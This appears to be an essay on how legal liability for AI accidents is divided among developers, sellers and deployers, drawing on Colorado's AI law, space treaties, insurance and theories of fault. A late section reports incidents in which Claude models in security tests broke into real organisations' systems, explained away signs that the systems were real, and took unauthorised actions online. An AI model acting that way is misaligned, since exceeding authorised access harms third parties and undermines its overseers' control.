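According to TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, the first version excused a developer that had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and could not have foreseen it. Rodriguez then replaced it with a version that made the developer liable if the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, if the developer had intended or reasonably anticipated the way the deployer used it, or if the deployer's own data and judgement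 had not materially altered the output. A court would set each company's percentage of fault, and either could recover the other's share. This comes close to combining Article V's promise to the victim with Article IV's division by fault.

Rodriguez argued that a company buying an AI system may not know everything about it, and that people would otherwise sue the buyer for bias that came from the developer. Business groups replied that developers do not make hiring decisions and cannot see enough of their customers' data to know whether a decision was unlawful. Adams Price, who chaired the Colorado Technology Association's board, told senators, "Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability". The state's chief data officer warned that a vendor's misuse of an AI system could create substantial liability for the state.

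KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reports that an agreement seemed close on Sunday night but fell apart on Monday, mainly over liability. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) adds that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful". Lawmakers instead postponed the 2024 law to June 2026.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it before then. The governor signed the bill on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In discrimination cases over decisions that an automated system materially influenced, courts will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer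 had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

The business groups largely got what they wanted. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the software company and 40 per cent to the employer. If the software company is bankrupt, the applicant gets $40,000 unless existing discrimination law makes the employer liable for the rest. She also has to sue both companies to have any chance of full payment, which is a burden if she has never heard of the software company.

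### Indemnity clauses between AI companies

An indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's liability, can make the final shares very different from the court's percentages. Suppose B's contract with A obliges B to cover everything A has to pay. With all three solvent, A would bear nothing, B €4.8 million and C €1.2 million. If B were bankrupt, its promise would be almost worthless and A would be back at about €4.29 million.

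A cap on recourse has a similar effect. If A's terms limit what B can recover from it to €100,000, and the neighbours collect everything from B, B gets €100,000 from A and €1.2 million from C. B bears the remaining €4.7 million, although the court found A mainly at fault. The neighbours are still paid in full, but the clause may bankrupt B and leave A with little reason to correct its model.

Article V allows any split that the launching States choose. That is reasonable for governments that negotiate a launch together, but less so where one side writes the contract. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another model, which strengthens the model provider's position. They also note that large corporate customers can influence their suppliers, so power doesn't always lie with the developer. Indemnities also run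 in both directions. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants.

Colorado's new act voids any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer for its own violations of anti-discrimination law through automated decisions. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for, provided the developer had met its own duties under the act. Companies may still insure themselves. *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, advises businesses to check their AI contracts for terms that conflict with the ban.

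The act therefore keeps cost tied to fault but leaves the applicant exposed if a defendant is bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive protects the victim but lets companies shift the cost of their fault to others by contract. A legislature could combine the two by giving the victim full payment and forbidding a company to pass the cost of its own fault on to a weaker one.

### When a rich developer pays for a careless deployer

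Joint and several liability can look unfair to the company with money. Suppose A was 5 per cent to blame for the accident and C, which ignored repeated alarms, was 95 per cent. A's share of the €6 million is €300,000. If C is bankrupt, A pays the full €6 million, twenty times its share. Lawyers who expect this outcome will sue the richest defendant, and developers may respond by raising prices or refusing small customers.

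Recourse partly answers the objection. If C is solvent, A recovers €5.7 million from it and bears only its own share. But A has to pay first and wait, and it has to pay lawyers to pursue C. If recovery took three years, the delay would cost A €855,000 at 5 per cent simple interest, though a court may award some of that back.

If C cannot pay, recourse is useless, and either A or the neighbours must bear the loss. Unlike the neighbours, A contributed a little to the accident and could have asked C or B for proof of insurance before supplying them. This argument for making A pay is weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, because it does not choose its users.

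Separate liability also gives companies a reason to put the riskiest work in a firm with few assets. If B exists mainly to do the fine-tuning and has no assets, A keeps the profits from licensing its model while the neighbours bear B's share of the losses from every accident. Joint liability removes that advantage by letting the neighbours recover B's share from A.

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes a middle course in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). He would set each company's share by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was, from the choice of training goal to the final use. He would keep joint and several liability for cases where nobody can cleanly separate the contributions. On this approach, B might well deserve more than 30 per cent, because it chose to adapt the model for chemicals.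 The method does not turn these considerations into percentages, so two careful judges could reach different shares.

Hilbert recognises that victims would struggle to prove each party's share. He points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up contaminated land, as a model, and describes it as making each contributor liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. In practice, American courts usually go further and hold each polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

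A 2009 US Supreme Court case shows how a company can limit its liability to its own share. Two railways had leased land to a chemical distributor that polluted a larger site in California. Their plot was 19 per cent of the site, the lease covered 45 per cent of the distributor's years there, and chemicals spilled on the plot accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6 per cent, then raised the result by half to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the final figure of 9 per cent. The distributor had gone out of business, so the public authorities that had cleaned up the site could not recover most of the cost.

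An AI developer would find it much harder to produce such figures, because a model trained by two companies has no equivalent of a plot of land. A would usually fail to prove a division and would owe the neighbours full damages. If A succeeded, the neighbours would again bear the risk of B's bankruptcy. The rule's one clear advantage over Article IV's equal split is that it rewards the company that keeps good records. A legislature could keep that advantage without hurting the neighbours by using the company's evidence only to divide the cost among A, B and C.

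Kretschmer and colleagues would assign liability according to the source of the error and the way the system operates. The developer of a number-plate reader for a car park would be responsible for updating it when a country changes its plates, while the car park's operator would be responsible for losses from fake plates. For systems that companies keep updating with new data, such as chatbots, developer and deployer would be jointly liable for harm that users or others cause by manipulating the data. Whoever adapts an open model for a particular purpose would be liable first. If A had published its model openly, the neighbours would therefore have to claim first against B, which is bankrupt.

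They also propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and developers could not pass this duty down to deployers or users by contract. Compensation alone does not repair the system, and B may have sold the same one to fifty other warehouses. C can switch off its own copy, but it cannot retrain the model or warn B's other customers.

The case for making a rich developer cover a bankrupt company's share is strongest for bystanders such as the neighbours, and weaker for D, which could have bargained for protection or bought insurance. If A, B and C each owed D only their own share of its €4 million loss and B was bankrupt, D would recover €2.8 million and bear the remaining €1.2 million. D already takes this kind of commercial risk with its other suppliers.

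## Who answers to the victim and who pays in the end

The warehouse's neighbours could at least sue A, B and C. Under the space treaties, one government claims from another, and neither the injured person nor the company that launched the satellite takes part. National law then determines how much of the cost the company bears.

### How a government claims

Under Article VIII of the Liability Convention, the victim's State of nationality may claim first, then the State where the damage happened, then the State where the victim permanently lives. If debris injures a Brazilian permanent resident of Portugal while she is on holiday in Spain, Brazil may claim for her. Spain may claim if Brazil does not, and Portugal may claim only if neither of the others has claimed or announced that it will. No government has to claim, and the Convention does not require a government that receives compensation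 to pass it on to her.

A State that has no diplomatic relations with the launching State can ask another government to deliver its claim. If both States are UN members, it can also ask the UN Secretary-General. The one-year deadline can start later if the claimant could not reasonably have known about the damage or who the launching State was. The claimant can revise its claim until a year after the full extent of the damage becomes known, which would matter for radiation injuries that appear slowly.

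If the dispute reaches a Claims Commission, each government appoints one member, and they choose the chair together or leave the choice to the Secretary-General. Neither government can block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chair then decides alone.

Unless both governments agreed to be bound, they need only consider the award in good faith. The commission must publish its award and reasons, so a government's refusal to pay would be public. Perry notes that the Convention has no means of enforcement and that a hostile government might not follow the recommendation.

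The injured person can instead sue in the launching State's own courts, where a judgment would bind the defendant. Her government cannot claim under the Convention for the same damage while that suit is running. The neighbours in the warehouse case would normally have only the court route, which is probably better for them because they would not need a foreign ministry to take up their claim.

### How governments pass the cost on

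Fritz describes a two-layer system in which States are liable to the outside world and operators often bear the cost internally. Perry gives eight examples of countries whose governments have a right of recourse against the operator, including Britain, Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea. Many of them cap the operator's share at the amount its compulsory insurance covers.

In Britain, an operator must indemnify the government for claims that its activities cause. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, licences have typically capped that duty at €60 million, but the regulator did not have to grant a cap. The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025, in force since 18 February 2026, changed "may" to "must", so the regulator now has to set one, as European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* explains. The cap limits what the operator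 owes the government and certain other bodies, according to the UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). A report reposted by ISS Tracker, *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market*, gives the current figure as €60 million and quotes a space lawyer who expects it to change.

Suppose a British launch did €200 million of damage in Norway. The British government would owe Norway the full sum and could recover €60 million from the operator. Taxpayers would pay the remaining €140 million.

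The United States relies first on private insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each launch, meaning the largest loss it reasonably expects, and the operator must carry insurance for that amount or show that it can pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the requirement is capped at $500 million for claims by third parties and $100 million for damage to government property. These caps can be lower if insurers do not offer that much coverage at a reasonable cost.

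The government may pay successful claims above the insured amount, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion at today's consumer prices. If the FAA set the maximum probable loss at $200 million and a rocket did $700 million of damage, the insurer would pay $200 million and the government could pay the other $500 million. The liable companies would have to pay any losses above both limits.

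The government's layer of cover is not guaranteed. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, lets the government pay only if Congress provides the money or passes a law allowing the payment. It excludes losses from the operator's wilful misconduct and covers only licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. SpaceNews reported that Congress extended this deadline from 2025.

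If the FAA's estimate is too low, taxpayers carry more of the risk. *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) cites findings by Congress's audit office that the estimating method has at times been outdated.

These rules mostly concern launch and re-entry. The insurance broker Gallagher Specialty, in *Regulatory developments in the space race* (2026), reports that Britain and Greece require liability insurance for satellites in orbit but the United States does not. Large American operators often carry that risk themselves. A start-up cannot do so as safely, and a government that is liable for damage caused by an uninsured start-up may recover little from it, even with a right of recourse.

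### The case for channelling and Perry's objection

Channelling sends victims' claims to one designated party, whoever was at fault. The Convention does this only loosely, since several States can be liable for one launch and victims can still sue in national courts. Even so, the victim's government does not have to trace a faulty valve back through a foreign supply chain.

The main advantage of designating one party to compensate the victim is that this party can usually pay. Governments rarely go bankrupt, and the law can require a private company to carry insurance. Claims should also move faster, because the victim can be paid before anyone decides who was at fault. The three years it took to settle the Cosmos 954 claim suggest that diplomacy has been slow, but a claim against an insurer could be faster.

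Channelling also makes insurance cheaper. If every supplier might be sued, each has to buy cover against the same accident. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* avoids much of this duplication by requiring the launch operator's single policy to protect the government and the operator's contractors and customers as well. The companies must also waive claims against one another, so each bears its own losses if a rocket explodes with a customer's satellite on board.

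Perry's objection to the rule on hijacked satellites also applies to private launches, because the Convention makes the government liable rather than the company. The government may also become too cautious about approving launches. As Perry accepts, recourse partly answers his objection, because it passes the cost back to the operator.

A cap on liability weakens an operator's incentive to prevent large accidents. Suppose an operator could spend €1 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of a €500 million accident. The precaution would save €5 million in expected losses, but with a €60 million cap it would save the operator only €600,000, so the operator would have no financial reason to take it. This is tolerable in space law because the government that bears the excess also licenses the launch and can require the precaution. A cap on AI liability would be harder to defend where no regulator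 checks the system before use.

### Which AI company should pay first

Copying the space rule literally would make governments pay for AI accidents and then recover the money from companies. A State's liability for private launches makes sense partly because the Outer Space Treaty requires the State to authorise and supervise them. Governments do not approve every warehouse system or chatbot, so one of the companies involved is the more natural first payer for AI accidents.

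Nuclear law channels liability almost entirely to the plant's operator. Under the main international conventions, the operator is strictly liable, and victims generally cannot claim from the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. The operator must carry insurance, can usually limit its total liability, and can recover the money from others only in narrow cases, such as when a contract expressly allows it. The United States gets a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant owners to buy insurance and to contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover. This arrangement suits a plant with one licensed operator at a fixed address much better than a general AI model, which may run in thousands of places at once and whose developer may be the only party able to correct it.

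If every claim went to the developer, A would owe the neighbours the full €6 million. A is probably rich and easy to insure, and it could correct a flaw in its model for every customer. But it may know nothing about C's chemicals. The neighbours would also have to find out whose model was inside a system that B had sold to C under another name. If A had published its weights, it could not charge B for the risk or refuse to supply B, so developers like A might stop publishing their models.

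Directing victims' claims to the deployer is the option closest to nuclear law. The neighbours know where C's warehouse is. C chose to bring the system into a residential area, knows what it stores there, and could be required to prove it is insured before opening. But C cannot inspect the model and may have signed terms that limit what it can recover from A and B. If those terms capped recovery at €100,000 from each, C would bear €5.8 million of the loss, although a court had put its share of the fault at 20 per cent.

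The third candidate is whoever sells the system under its own brand, here B. It has contracts with both A and C, so it can raise its prices, demand information and pass costs on to either. The Product Liability Directive uses the brand to identify one of the parties liable, and adds the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, so that the victim has somebody within reach. But it does not make one company answer for every claim. The brand is also more useful to a chatbot's user, who sees it on the screen, than to a neighbour who has only seen a warehouse, and B is the company most likely to be small.

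The table uses the earlier fault shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It assumes that A and C can pay and that B has no insurance. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Claims go only to | Neighbours receive if B is bankrupt | First payer's final cost with full recourse, all solvent | First payer's final cost if contracts bar recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| B, seller under its own brand | 0 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
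| C, deployer | 6.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

For a dangerous site, the deployer is the best party to pay first, provided that the law requires it to insure and stops its suppliers from excluding recourse by contract. For a consumer product that harms its user, the brand owner is a better choice. The victim should also be able to pursue the other parties, because otherwise a lapsed insurance policy would leave the neighbours with nothing, as in B's row of the table. Making those parties jointly and severally liable as a backup would close that gap.

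Recourse would also meet Perry's objection, if courts can work out who contributed what. Hilbert offers a starting point by matching responsibility to the choices each company made. The developer would answer for the system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known failures, and the deployer for choices such as the setting, instructions and safeguards. On that approach, A should pay for a mistake about chemicals that it knew its model made, and C for describing its stock wrongly.

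### What insurers cover now

All of this depends on insurance that companies can buy, and in 2026 many insurers are moving the other way. The standard wording for much American business insurance comes from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO has published three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

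- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

If insurers in the warehouse's country used the same wording, the first clause could remove C's cover for the neighbours' injuries and the third could remove B's. Both companies would still owe the money, but they would have to pay it out of their own funds. C would probably argue that the injuries arose from the chemicals, while its insurer would probably argue that they arose from the AI.

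Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. She expects insurers to start using them soon. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services, and that most clients have not checked their policies.

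Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies have not bought insurance specifically for AI. She thinks insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in this gap, but her account is consistent with the other accounts.

Many insurance policies still do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. The omission may help a policyholder, since the insurer could have explicitly excluded the risk, but a long dispute would still delay payment to a family waiting for repairs.

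Insurance brokers are resisting the broadest exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Brokers have a financial interest in placing cover, but the warehouse example illustrates Studer's point. The experts Saini cites are least sure about rogue agents, which may do damage using access that the company gave them.

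Some insurers have started to sell cover for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages if an AI tool performs worse than it did when assessed. A flaw in A's model from the start might not qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also launched in 2025, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. In early 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced cover for its agents on that basis. Such insurance could partly serve the same purpose as a launch licence, because a careless company would pay more or get no policy.

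One flaw can cause many accidents at once, which makes the losses harder to insure. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims together.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a €10 million accident. It expects to pay for about one accident a year, so it needs roughly €10,000 from each warehouse, plus its costs. If all of them run B's system and a bad update causes 40 accidents in one night, the insurer owes €400 million and has collected about €10 million. Launch risk is easier to insure partly because two rockets seldom fail at once for the same reason.

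### Whether governments back AI losses

No government appears to run a scheme for AI like the American layer of government cover above launch insurance. In September 2026 Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed four policy changes to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market. In that paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen argues that such a market would speed up AI adoption. There is also an academic proposal for government-backed AI insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act.

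A government would first need a rough idea of how much it was promising to pay. The FAA can estimate the worst plausible loss from a launch because it knows the rocket, the route and who lives underneath. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an essay in AI Frontiers, suggests borrowing a method from American terrorism insurance. The government describes an imaginary attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port, and asks insurers what they would lose. The same exercise for a failure in a popular AI model would show how many insurance policies depend on that model, even if nobody could say how likely the failure was.

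Government cover would also subsidise AI companies unless they paid for it. If the government covered every loss above €50 million for free, a developer would have less reason to prevent the largest accidents. A fee that rose with the number of systems built on a model would reduce the subsidy, and so would a right of recourse against a company that had ignored known dangers.

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended in November that liability be eased so that companies would disclose more. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures without reducing the compensation victims receive. Protecting companies from victims' claims would reduce that compensation, unless the government also required insurance or paid the difference, as American launch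 law tries to do.

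## What fault means when an autonomous system errs

Fault often decides who pays in the end. Space law uses it to decide liability for damage in orbit and to divide the cost of a collision, and a court would probably use it to divide liability among A, B and C after the warehouse accident. Fault is harder to apply when no person made the decision that caused the damage, and the Liability Convention does not define it.

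### Rival readings of Article III

The drafters deliberately left fault undefined. Critics whom Li cites call this a fundamental flaw, since nobody can measure fault without a standard of care. Dennerley (2018), in *State liability for space object collisions*, points out that no other liability regime in international law is based on fault, so there is no similar treaty to borrow a definition from.

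Fault can be read as negligence. Drawing on the word's ordinary and legal meanings, Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, concludes that a State is at fault if it did not act reasonably, in the circumstances, to prevent the damage. He also notes a wider meaning, under which a State is at fault if it chose an action that led to damage when another would have avoided it. That comes close to strict liability, because in hindsight there is nearly always a harmless alternative.

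Another reading equates fault with breaking an international obligation. Under the general law of State responsibility, a State answers for conduct that breaches its obligations, whether or not anyone was careless. In space the main obligation is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires States to act with "due regard" to the interests of other States. States also have a general duty of due diligence, which requires effort rather than success. Chatzipanagiotis explains that a State must do its best to reduce the risk, and must make rules for its companies and enforce them. The duty becomes stricter for more dangerous activities and as technology improves.

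Another reading judges fault by what careful operators do. Since 2007, for example, voluntary United Nations guidelines have recommended that operators avoid break-ups and clear satellites out of crowded orbits after their missions. National space laws, certification rules and technical standards can also show what other operators regard as normal care. Chatzipanagiotis is more cautious about industry practice, because competition can push a whole industry towards unsafe habits. The voluntary standards do not bind States, so departing from one is evidence of fault rather than fault in itself.

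The choice of reading can decide a case. In February 2009 a working American satellite, Iridium 33, collided with Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had been defunct for more than a decade. Under the negligence reading, the main question would be whether the American operator should have seen the danger and moved its satellite. Under the breach reading, it might be whether Russia failed to show due regard for others by leaving a defunct satellite in a busy orbit. The guidelines would have helped little, since Russia launched the satellite in 1993, before they existed. Neither government brought a claim, so no commission had to choose between the two readings.

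Dennerley would fill the gap by borrowing from general international law. The Outer Space Treaty already makes that law apply in space, and all States share it, whereas negligence law differs from country to country. It also suits a claim against a government better than a search for one careless official does. Its weakness is that "due regard" and "due diligence" are almost as vague as "fault". Practice can supply the missing detail, and Chatzipanagiotis cites Dennerley in support of using national space laws and recognised technical standards to do this. The most workable answer is to combine the two, using general law to establish the duty and accepted practice to determine how much care it requires.

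### Whose fault counts

Chatzipanagiotis links Article III's phrase "persons for whom it is responsible" to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. On this reading, if a private operator tests its satellite badly, the operator's State is at fault.

In his view, autonomy does not change this, because the "person" is the company that operates the satellite, not the satellite itself. He notes that another scholar, G.A. Long, disagrees. Long thinks a decision by an intelligent space object is not the fault of any such person, although the State may still be responsible for it under Article VI. Long is probably right about the decision itself, but the operator may have been careless months earlier, when it bought the system or left it unattended.

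The phrase is harder to apply to a company that only supplies the AI. Suppose a French company operates a satellite that France launched, and another French company wrote the satellite's navigation software. If France is responsible for all its nationals, the software company's mistakes count as French fault. On a narrower reading they might not, because Article VI concerns national activities in outer space, which may not include writing software in an office in Toulouse.

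A foreign supplier is even harder to hold liable. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of space lawyers, leaves open who is liable if the faulty system came from a foreign AI developer. If the supplier were Canadian, Canada would probably not be a launching State. When States were drafting the Convention, Japan considered that manufacturing a space object, or giving technical help with its manufacture, did not by itself amount to procuring its launch.

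The claimant's best argument would then be that the French operator was at fault for accepting the software without proper tests. This argument works for a flaw that a careful buyer would have found. For a hidden flaw, the claimant may have to rely on national product liability law, if that covers its loss.

The working group also argues that when a satellite is sold in orbit, responsibility for its AI should pass to the new operator, because the operator controls the mission and the developer may know little about it. That is sensible for decisions about where the satellite goes, but less convincing if the developer still updates the software, because a faulty update that caused a collision would be the developer's doing.

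### Two satellites that move into each other's path

Suppose Norway has launched satellite X and Brazil has launched satellite Y, each for a private company. Both satellites have automatic collision avoidance. They are due to pass 400 metres apart, with Y above X. Each system knows its own satellite's position but takes the other's from the same public catalogue, which is out of date and lists X above Y.

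X's system therefore calculates that Y is just below and raises X by 200 metres, while Y's system calculates that X is just above and lowers Y by 200 metres. The two satellites collide. No controller intervened, and both systems worked as designed.

Chatzipanagiotis would look for fault in what people did or failed to do about the launch and operation of the satellites. His list includes the quality of the data, testing, updates, warnings about the system's limits, and the possibility of human intervention. In the example, that gives Brazil several lines of attack against Norway:

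- **Design.** X's system relied on one source of tracking data. Chatzipanagiotis cites a warning that a single source is not good enough for automating critical safety decisions.
- **Testing.** The company may have tested the system only against debris, which never moves out of the way. A test against another satellite with its own avoidance system might have revealed the problem.
- **Supervision.** The system may not have alerted anyone, or nobody may have been on duty to contact the other operator.
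- **Reliance.** The company may have let the system act alone before it had good evidence that this was safe.

Norway itself could also be at fault if it licensed the satellite without asking about any of these points.

Chatzipanagiotis would also find fault if the AI caused damage that a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided. A human controller with a day's warning would probably have contacted the other company before moving, so X's operator fails this test. He treats the test only as a minimum, because machines can do some things better than people, and the comparison makes no sense for tasks beyond human ability. If the warning had come 90 seconds before the collision, no controller could have done much, and fault would again depend on design and testing.

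Li pays more attention to the AI's own decision. He thinks proving fault would probably require understanding how the system reached it. If several systems were involved, the claimant would also have to find out whether the fault lay in the one that analysed the data or the one that carried out the manoeuvre. He proposes standards of care written for AI. A standard might, for example, require every avoidance system to announce a planned move to nearby satellites. That would make the inquiry much easier, because a commission could compare what X's system did with what the standard required. Until States agree on such standards, though, his approach gives a commission little to apply.

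The working group discusses a similar accident, in which an avoidance system misreads its sensors and damages another satellite. It suggests that the fault might lie in the programming, testing or deployment of the AI rather than in the behaviour of the State or of people for whom the State is responsible. This distinction is hard to accept, because people do the programming, testing and deployment. If they work for the operator, then under Chatzipanagiotis's approach their mistakes are the State's fault. The working group also asks whether the operator or the AI developer was at fault, which is a more useful question, particularly when the two come from different countries.

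Y's operator may have made the same mistakes. Article III has no rule for a claimant that is also to blame, and the defence in Article VI concerns strict liability. A commission would probably reduce the compensation, because Article XII requires it to follow justice and equity. If Y was worth €40 million, X was worth €10 million and both sides were equally at fault, Norway might owe €20 million and Brazil €5 million. Brazil would also have to prove its case, beginning with which object hit its satellite. This is often impossible with debris, which is the subject of Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026).

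If both companies had taken every reasonable precaution, each would bear its own loss. Chatzipanagiotis accepts that some accidents will end this way. He would not extend strict liability to orbit. He prefers non-binding traffic rules, safety standards that specify results instead of methods, and having operators insure their own satellites.

### Choices at each stage of an AI system

The warehouse system, like a satellite, cannot be careless. Mindy Duffourc, a law lecturer at Maastricht University whose work appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), observes that the law can hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour. Yet AI products behave, unlike a kettle, which only has a good or bad design. She proposes a new category of product defect, the "risk management defect". This would bring product law closer to a fault inquiry,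 because companies can manage risk well or badly.

Hilbert traces an AI system's behaviour to human choices in five layers. The table applies his layers to the warehouse, with invented examples of fault.

| Layer | Who chooses | What they choose | Possible fault in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developer | What the training rewards | A rewarded confident answers and did not penalise dangerous ones |
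| Training | Developer, and here the fine-tuner | The data and the corrections | B trained the system on records from sites that held only harmless goods |
| Deployment | Seller and deployer | The setting, instructions, safeguards and warnings | B left out a lock against dangerous mixtures, and C ran the system at night with nobody on site |
| Use | User | The particular instructions | C's staff entered stock under the wrong name |
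| Later oversight | User and operator | Whether to watch for problems and correct them | C ignored a near miss the week before |

A system's objective can cause harm even when everyone means well. Hilbert describes an American health algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs instead of medical need, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. The mistake was in what the designers chose to predict, so a search for a malfunction would not have found it.

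He uses dice to explain why a more specific choice carries more responsibility. Someone who makes a loaded die knows which number will come up, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the range of possible results. A language model resembles a die with very many sides, because its developer shapes how likely different answers are without choosing any particular one. The developer is therefore less to blame for a single harmful answer than a person who wrote it would be. But the developer is still responsible for how likely harmful answers are, which means asking whether a safer design was available and whether the developer warned people about the remaining risk.

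This scheme is better at showing who made which choice than who chose badly. Developer A deliberately picked its training data, but so does every developer, and most of them hurt nobody. A court applying negligence law still has to decide what a careful company would have done differently.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, worries that if the law allocated liability by blame alone, everyone involved could point to the system's autonomy to avoid liability. Copying the law on human agents could make matters worse, because under that law employers and clients tend to be less liable when they have less control over the agent. A company could then reduce its liability by failing to supervise its AI.

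Kolt would ask instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The evidence would include who had seen the safety tests, who could change the system, and who had the money and technical skill. In the warehouse, A could retrain the model, B could add a lock, and C could put somebody on the night shift. All three could have prevented the accident, so the test directs attention to what each could have done rather than identifying one culprit.

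The part about resources is relevant to who should pay the neighbours first, but not to fault, because being richer than B does not make A more careless.

Kolt also draws on American agency law, which makes people liable for harm caused by their negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. The same categories work for AI. C might have been negligent in selecting B's system without asking how B had tested it, or in supervising it. B might have been negligent in training it.

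That law also expects more of an agent with special skills, so a system built for chemicals would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt warns that large developers might avoid building specialised systems to escape the higher standard, and leave that work to smaller companies that do it less safely.

### Fault in the set-up and fault in the training

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

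The mistakes in the set-up are easy to describe as fault. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Checking, monitoring and setting limits are ordinary precautions, and a court could decide that somebody should have taken them without understanding how a model reasons.

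Fault in training is much harder to establish. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). By September it had changed its mind. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the task even when that could cause harm. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still continued unless the evidence was unmistakable.

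Anthropic searched the training for a cause and found no single one. Some practice tasks were flawed and had no legitimate solution, and models sometimes took improper steps in them, reasoning that the setting was simulated. But this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic could not conclude that the training had taught it.

A claimant would therefore struggle to name the precaution Anthropic should have taken. In a simulated version of one test, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the model from the most serious incident. That suggests better training was possible, but a court should ask what was possible when the company trained the older model. Anthropic then had only early versions of some exercises that later seemed to help.

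The organisations affected could probably rely on the set-up alone to show fault, since Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The training would matter more in dividing the cost between Anthropic and its testing partner, which contributed to the open connection but not to how the models reasoned. It would matter most where the set-up worked as planned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Because that access was intended, any fault would lie in the training, the safeguards, the instructions or the supervision.

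All of this comes from an investigation by Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, although its second account was harsher on the company than its first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

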